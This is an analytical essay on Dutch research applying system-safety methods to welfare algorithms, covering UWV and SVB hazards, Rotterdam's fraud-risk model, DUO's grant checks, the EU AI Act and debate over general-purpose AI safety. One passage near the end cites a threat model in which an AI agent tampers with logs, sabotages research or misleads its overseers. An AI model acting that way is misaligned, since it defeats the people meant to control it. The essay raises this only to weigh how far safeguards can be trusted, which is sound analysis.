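*Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare*, a 2025 conference paper by Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe based on Segeren's thesis, examines how algorithms could harm citizens at UWV and at SVB, the agency that pays state pensions and child benefit. The analysis does not start from an accident. It draws on documents and eight interviews. Only one interviewee worked at either agency, in UWV's enforcement division, so parts of the control structures are assumptions.

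Before starting on STPA, they carried out an actor analysis, which maps who is involved in a problem, what each party wants and what it has the power to do. They did this partly because system safety developed in fields where people largely agree on what is safe, which is not the case in welfare. The agencies' work also crosses so many organisational boundaries that the analyst first has to find out which parties to include in the system diagram.

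The actor analysis found four pairs of conflicting demands. The agencies need algorithms to do their work but must also protect citizens from them. They must be careful with individuals and efficient overall, serve citizens and catch fraudsters, and tailor solutions to each person while treating people equally. The balance shifts with the political mood. Efficiency and catching fraud dominated in the early 2010s, care for citizens became more prominent after the scandal, and Segeren and colleagues see efficiency becoming a priority again amid enthusiasm for AI and staff shortages.

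They then listed six losses. A citizen may use benefits without being entitled to them, miss out on benefits, have a benefit wrongly assessed, face unjust or disproportionate investigations and penalties, get help inefficiently, or be unable to exercise their rights. Three hazards can lead to these losses, and each has its own scenario.

| Hazard | Losses | How it can come about |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms use flawed logic | Wrong assessment, unjust investigation, inefficient help | Developers know too little about citizens' lives, and managers who watch fixed targets do not notice |
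| Algorithms use flawed information | Unjust use of benefits, wrong assessment, unjust investigation | Agencies exchange data that are wrong, out of date or differently defined |
| Citizens misunderstand the role of algorithms | Unjust use of benefits, missed benefits, inability to exercise rights | Agencies explain little, and supervisors know too little to help |

The thesis also describes an existing safeguard at UWV, where 30% of the cases that reach investigators are chosen at random, so an investigator does not know whether a risk model picked the person. SVB planned to do the same, but its new model would learn from fraud that officials had already found, much as the monitoring list did in the childcare scandal. Segeren considers whether such models should be barred from learning from known cases altogether.

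The hazards are too general to be very useful. Segeren defines "flawed" as incorrect, incomplete or inaccurate. Any record of a person's life is incomplete, so by this definition an agency is always in a hazardous state and no constraint can prevent this. The hazards are general because the scope is broad. A diagram that includes parliament, the press, two agencies and their supervisors leaves little room for decisions about individual payments. Segeren and colleagues acknowledge that general hazards become harder to specify as the scope widens. They also admit that they set no specific constraints, partly because doing so "proved difficult". The thesis had proposed some, including that an agency must have "sufficient understanding" of data it gets from elsewhere. That constraint is sensible but hard to enforce, since nobody can tell when an agency has violated it.

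The actor analysis did not resolve the conflicts it found. Stricter checks prevent people from using benefits unjustly but also subject more innocent people to investigation. The list of losses includes both unjust use and the investigation of innocent people, without giving either priority. Segeren acknowledges that the STPA did not explicitly use the actor analysis's findings about values.

### A worked example: flawed data in SUWInet

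SUWInet is a network through which UWV, SVB, municipalities and other organisations exchange data, often automatically. In Segeren's scenario, one organisation uses another's data without knowing that they are wrong, old or based on a different definition. The details that follow are invented.

Suppose an employer repays a disabled employee €200 a month in travel expenses. The organisation that keeps the income record counts this as income, but only wages count under the benefit rules. The loss to prevent is a benefit that is too low, and the hazard is that the agency calculates benefits from a figure whose definition differs from the one its program was written for.

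In the control structure, the employer reports to the record keeper, SUWInet passes the figure on, and the agency's program sets the payment. The employee is the one person who could spot the mistake, but receives only the decision, never sees the figure behind it, and has no way of reporting the mistake. The unsafe control action is the program lowering the benefit because of the €200. This would be the right action if the €200 were wages, so an analyst has to state the context as well as the action. In the loss scenario, no one makes an error. The record keeper applies its own definition, the network transmits the figure correctly, and the program follows the benefit rules, but neither organisation is responsible for comparing the definitions.

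As an illustration, a safety constraint could read: "The agency may not lower a benefit because of another organisation's data until it has shown the citizen the figure and given them four weeks to dispute it." A program can enforce this constraint and an auditor can count the violations, which is not true of a duty to understand the data.

When the figure is right, the constraint makes the agency overpay for four more weeks. The state can write off the overpayment at the treasury's expense or make the citizen repay it, in which case the constraint has reduced one loss on the list and increased another. STPA cannot make this choice, but it turns a vague conflict between care and efficiency into a question that a minister or parliament can answer.

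### What explanations could do in Rotterdam

In *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) examine how far explaining Rotterdam's algorithm would have helped with such problems. The city used a machine-learning model to help choose which people on social assistance to re-examine. In 2019 the model prompted 22% of the city's fraud investigations. Rotterdam stopped using it in 2021, and journalists coordinated by Lighthouse Reports later found that it performed poorly and selected people from vulnerable groups too often.

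The model drew on 315 pieces of information about each person, and nobody could readily see how it combined them. Explainable AI is a set of techniques for making such results understandable. Buszydlik and colleagues used STPA to construct five scenarios in which control could fail, assuming the explanations would be as good as possible.

| Scenario | Why control is unsafe | What explanations could do |
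|---|---|---|
| The data are poor or biased | Harmful action | Make officials think about the data, but not decide which are acceptable |
| Officials misinterpret the results | Missing action | Show part of the model's logic |
| Citizens do not know that a model selected them | Missing action | Nothing |
| Complaints come too late | Wrong time | Help people argue their case or lower their risk score |
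| A finding of "no fraud" does not protect people from repeated selection | Harmful action | Nothing useful |

Explanations could reasonably reduce the hazard in only two of the five cases, where officials misinterpret results and where complaints come late. Even these two are considerably difficult. With 315 variables there are 49,455 possible pairs, so an official can study only a fraction of their interactions. A citizen might get a counterfactual explanation, which lists what would have to be different for the model to reach another result. When the researchers tried one technique for this on the Rotterdam model, some explanations changed as many as 70 variables. The most important variable was age, which people cannot change. Attendance at appointments, which they can change, also affected the score.

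Addressing the other hazards requires changes to the organisation. A city can tell people how it selected them, and before opening another case, officials can check how often the person has already been investigated. A simpler model would not remove the need for either measure. With 315 variables, even a type of model that specialists consider easy to interpret would be hard for a person on social assistance to understand.

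The study is desk research. The city declined an interview, some links in the control diagram are assumptions, and the researchers did not test explanations on officials or citizens. They call their demonstration "empirical", but their finding that explanations help with two out of five scenarios is not a measurement, because it depends on how they divided the process. Another analyst might divide it into eight scenarios and find that explanations help with four. Buszydlik and colleagues accept that STPA involves such choices. Their argument about transparency does not depend on the count. Rotterdam did not tell people that a model had selected them for investigation, so they had no reason to ask for an explanation of the model.

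## Law, supervision and general-purpose AI, 2024 to 2026

People in Rotterdam could not challenge a model they did not know about. Legal theorists call power arbitrary when, among other things, the people subject to it cannot question it. The rule of law, the principle that a government must obey the law, exists largely to prevent such power. Nouws and Dobbe (2024) propose in *The Rule of Law for Artificial Intelligence in Public Administration* that agencies look for arbitrary power the way engineers look for hazards.

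### Arbitrary power as a hazard

Nouws and Dobbe take four forms of arbitrary conduct from legal theory: officials may decide by their own will instead of by reasons, the people affected may have no means to contest a decision, they may be unable to predict or understand it, or the decision may be unfair in the particular case. Software can contribute to each form. A programmer who has to turn a vague law into code may choose the rule, and a system that combines data from several organisations may leave a citizen with nobody to complain to. Even the officials who use complex software find it hard to predict. A statistical model may select someone because of how they differ from other people in the data, regardless of the merits of their case.

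In safety terms, the possibility of arbitrary conduct is a hazard, and the loss it can lead to is harm to citizens or an undesirable imbalance of power. Nouws and Dobbe's main example is DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants. Students who lived away from their parents received more money, and an algorithm first selected those who might be lying about their address. Five officials refined the selection, and outside firms visited the students' homes. Students could file an objection with DUO and then go to court, where judges annulled most of the accusations. Each judgment corrected only one case, and the algorithm continued to select students. In 2023, lawyers and journalists revealed that many of the accused belonged to ethnic minorities. DUO had never checked the system for bias.

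In the second form, the inability to contest, the loss is that an honest student has to repay a grant. The hazard is that DUO can keep accusing students through a method that nobody can challenge as a whole, and the safety constraint is that DUO must stop using a method whose results keep failing in court. The appeal is the legal safeguard that could enforce this constraint, provided the outcome reaches the system's designers. Nouws and Dobbe want such procedures to be able to send a system "back to its design mode", but they don't say how many lost cases should trigger this.

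An appeal is a rather weak control by the standards of system safety. Leveson prefers eliminating a hazard to controlling it, and controlling it to limiting the damage. Designers often prefer passive controls, such as a guard rail, to active ones, which somebody has to operate. An appeal works only if a student has the time and confidence to bring one. A rule that DUO cannot reclaim money before an official has heard the student would protect students who never appeal.

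The translation works less well for the other loss, the imbalance of power. A state is always more powerful than a student, so somebody must decide when the imbalance becomes "undesirable", and the chapter gives no threshold. Its argument is conceptual, and Nouws and Dobbe did not test it on an agency.

### How agencies design their systems

Sem Nouws then studied how arbitrary power gets into systems during their design. For the doctoral thesis *Curbing Algorithmic Kafka*, Nouws (2026) observed ten meetings of a consortium of 13 Dutch public bodies and interviewed its four project leaders. Nouws also interviewed people who had worked on algorithms at two municipalities, a province and a national agency, including programmers, policy officials and legal advisers.

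Staff divided themselves into "the business", which orders a system; ICT, which supplies it; and "compliance", which checks it against the law. The business formally takes the decisions, but it often knows too little to ask a precise question, so the developers end up defining the problem. Compliance officers tend to get involved late. One explained that compliance officers have no control over the money and "we cannot stop them". Politicians give little direction until there is an incident, after which officials start to cite political sensitivity to justify design choices.

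Nouws traces these habits to the assumptions that technical experts can settle political choices and that an algorithm is a product a client buys from a supplier. The consortium's remedies, including a public register of algorithms and standard conditions for buying them, rest on the same assumptions. The thesis also suggests why explicit safety goals were absent from the 2024 interviews. In the organisations Nouws studied, no one was clearly responsible for setting them.

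Nouws proposes four design principles. A team should be responsible for specifying the whole system, including its rules and the people who work with it. That specification should meet formal conditions. Politicians and officials should follow a fixed procedure for responding to each other's work, and checks and balances should prevent any group of designers from using its power arbitrarily.

The test was a simulation in one municipality of about 110,000 inhabitants. Councillors set four goals and four constraints for a system that pays allowances, and ranked humane treatment above the system's purpose. Officials then devised three designs, the third combining the first two. They recommended the third, though they had drawn maps only of the first two.

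The maps helped the officials understand one another's work. For example, a policy specialist who seemed to expect staff to check every application learned that there would be too many for this without automation. The safety check was less convincing. The officials compared their designs with the four forms of arbitrary conduct and concluded that they had dealt with them all, but Nouws observes that they trusted objection procedures to catch mistakes without working out how these would function. Such procedures had failed to correct DUO's algorithm. The councillors sent back eight questions, but the officials saw no need to revise anything. No citizens took part in the evaluation, which Nouws calls exploratory, and she says that its results do not generalise to other public bodies.

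### Who answers for the harm

Leveson's seventh lesson, that blame is the enemy of safety because people who fear it hide their mistakes, conflicts with the law, which entitles a citizen wronged by the state to an answer from someone. Nouws and Dobbe also think unclear responsibility is one way power becomes arbitrary. They address the conflict only briefly, saying that staff must be able to raise safety problems without fear of retaliation and that someone must follow up. For this they cite Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher known for the book *Just Culture*.

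In a just culture, as usually described, honest mistakes go unpunished and reckless ones are punished. Dekker objects that someone has to decide which are which, so an organisation has to settle three questions about process: who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, what part people who know the work play in that judgement, and how well safety reports are protected from the courts.

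If a caseworker at a benefits agency reports that debt collectors have been misreading a checkbox, the manager who designed the form should not alone decide whether the caseworker was careless, because the manager has an interest in the answer. A fair procedure makes it less likely that an operator is blamed for a whole system's failure. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for such an operator in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a review of lessons from past disasters.

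The three questions are not enough for the family that lost its payment plan. None of them mentions the person harmed, and the third may work against that person, because a report that helps protect other families could also be evidence this family needs. In his later work on restorative justice, Dekker asks instead who was hurt, what they need and who has the duty to provide it. These questions are much closer to a parent's position, but they rely on the state to admit what it did.

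Part of the conflict disappears once punishing an official is separated from holding the state liable. A court can order the state to pay without finding that a particular caseworker was reckless. An agency can promise not to discipline staff who report mistakes and still give a family the facts about their case.

Just culture was not designed for leaders who learn of the harm and carry on, and removing a minister is one of the few ways parliament can act on a ministry. Freedom to speak does not solve this problem either. Kroll and colleagues recount that engineers repeatedly warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather, but they did not control the decision. The compliance officer in Nouws's study was also free to object but could not stop a project.

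### The Dutch supervisor and the AI Act

If nobody inside an agency can stop a harmful system, an outside regulator has to. *Engineering a Safer World*, a forum essay named after Leveson's book, restates the control conditions as sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. The essay applies Leveson's ideas to the loss of control over AI and does not draw on the Delft work, but its four conditions are useful for assessing Dutch supervision.

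Since January 2023 the Dutch data protection authority has coordinated the supervision of algorithms. This mainly improves sensing and understanding, because the authority gathers signals from other regulators and reports on risks that concern more than one of them. The coordinating role did not give it new powers to act. It cannot order another inspectorate to intervene, and its power to fine an agency or ban its use of data comes from privacy law, which may not cover harms such as an appeal that comes too late to save someone's home.

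Even where the authority has powers, it can act late. In December 2021 it fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data in childcare benefits, almost a year after the government had fallen over the scandal. Leveson warns about such time lags in control loops. A fine that one part of the state pays to another also puts little pressure on those responsible.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties directly relevant to the Delft studies' findings. It classes AI systems as high-risk when public authorities use them to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. Before using such a system, an authority must assess its effects on fundamental rights and register its use. It must also tell people that it uses the system in decisions about them, which Rotterdam did not do. The staff who oversee the system need competence, training and authority,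 a requirement that addresses the case of the untrained official in the 2024 interviews. Breaches of fundamental-rights law can also count as serious incidents that must be reported, which provides a feedback channel.

The EU AI Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most rules on high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. Under the Act as adopted, systems intended for public authorities that were already in use need not comply until August 2030. Dutch regulators advised in 2024 that the data protection authority should supervise most high-risk uses, but only national legislation can give it that task and the accompanying powers.

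Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, criticises the Act for relying on product-safety standards, which focus on technical measures and cannot cover the setting in which people use a product. The criticism is accurate about the standards but understates the Act's duties on public authorities, which do concern use. A more serious gap is that the Act applies only to AI. The checkbox that debt collectors misread in the childcare scandal was not AI, and neither is a simple program that follows an unsuitable definition of income, so a regulator who starts from the list of AI systems will miss both.

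### Can general-purpose AI be safe?

Dobbe wrote that policy brief in February 2025 in response to the first International AI Safety Report, in which 96 experts reviewed the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can use for many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. The report's glossary defines safety as "avoiding harmful outputs" and a system as one or more models with additions such as an interface or content filters. Dobbe objects that these definitions leave out the user and the organisation, and therefore remedies such as training, work instructions or a ban.

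Dobbe mainly criticizes the experts for overlooking Leveson's first lesson and mistaking a model's reliability for safety. An accurate face-recognition system is reliable but dangerous in the hands of a government that persecutes a minority. Conversely, pilots can cope with wrong weather forecasts because they receive new measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes. It follows that work on models alone is not enough to ensure safety, and the report partly concedes this by noting that test conditions differ from the real world.

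The brief also calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggests that, in many safety-critical settings, it may be more logical to build simpler models or find other solutions. The argument rests on what Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". Software has few physical limits, so developers keep adding functions until nobody understands what it should or should not do. Dobbe regards generative AI as the extreme case, because even its developers cannot explain how it works inside.

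That stronger claim needs more support than the first. If a model cannot be safe in isolation, it cannot be unsafe in isolation either. "Safe general-purpose AI" may be an oxymoron when it describes a product with no fixed use, but an analyst can examine the setting in which a particular agency uses the product. To show that the agency should avoid the product, Dobbe would have to show that controls outside the model cannot contain its failures and that the alternative would do less harm.

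The best reply applies Dobbe's own weather example to a benefits agency. Suppose a general-purpose model drafts letters explaining benefit decisions. It has no access to payments, and an official checks each letter against the decision before sending it. Some errors will get through, but the model cannot stop anyone's income. A simpler model that stops payments automatically could do much more damage, and the Dutch scandals occurred without general-purpose AI.

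The reply weakens as models become able to act. *Engineering a Safer World* points out that an AI agent, unlike a valve or a runway, can act on the people and systems meant to control it, and might tamper with logs, sabotage research or mislead an overseer. A safeguard outside the model then offers less protection, because the model may be able to weaken it. Dobbe's caution is most persuasive for agents with broad access and least persuasive for a model that drafts text within narrow limits.

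In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), Shalaleh Rismani, Dobbe and AJung Moon applied STPA to three cases: a linear regression, a reinforcement-learning system and a generative model of the kind used in chatbots. They looked at how companies develop the systems as well as how people use them. The main steps of STPA needed only a few adaptations, which they turned into a guideline called PHASE. The study shows that STPA can be applied to generative AI, which is some evidence against the idea that such models are beyond analysis, but it does not show that companies using the guideline cause less harm.

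The first International AI Safety Report mentioned system safety as a way to combine engineering with management, though Dobbe notes that its executive summary omitted this. The second edition, from February 2026, recommends "defence in depth", or several layers of safeguards, and discusses how society can become more resilient. This moves some way towards Dobbe's position, but adding layers does not replace analysing how they interact. If the same pressure to launch quickly weakens the tests, the filters and the monitoring, they may all fail together.

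### Uptake outside Delft

An article by Kroll and colleagues, who work at American universities and Google Research, cites the 2024 interview study by Delfos and colleagues for the idea that understanding an accident at system level makes system-level remedies possible. It also cites Dobbe's brief on how technical approaches shift responsibility to developers and users. These citations show that the Delft work has readers elsewhere, but they do not confirm its findings, because the article draws its lessons from existing accounts of disasters and does not test the Delft approach on a new system.

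In the Delft work, Delfos and colleagues recommend a just culture, but Kroll and colleagues warn that managers cannot simply put a culture in place. Critics inside an organisation make a difference only if they have independence, information and some influence over decisions. Documentation can also become a ritual that protects only the organisation.

Kroll and colleagues' most useful example for government comes from the technology industry. Large internet companies practise "site reliability engineering", in which managers agree beforehand how much failure a service may have. Once failures exceed this "error budget", managers delay new features. They can usually override the rule, but doing so is deliberately made difficult. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that this discipline accepts some failure, whereas system safety tries to avoid the defined losses altogether.

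An agency could use the same device to decide when an algorithm must return to its designers. As an invented example, DUO might agree to suspend its selection method whenever judges annul more than 20 of every 100 accusations that reach them. The compliance officer could then cite a rule instead of having to persuade the department that controls the budget. But students who go to court are not typical of all those accused, and DUO could keep the count low by making objections harder, so it would also need to re-examine a random sample of uncontested accusations.
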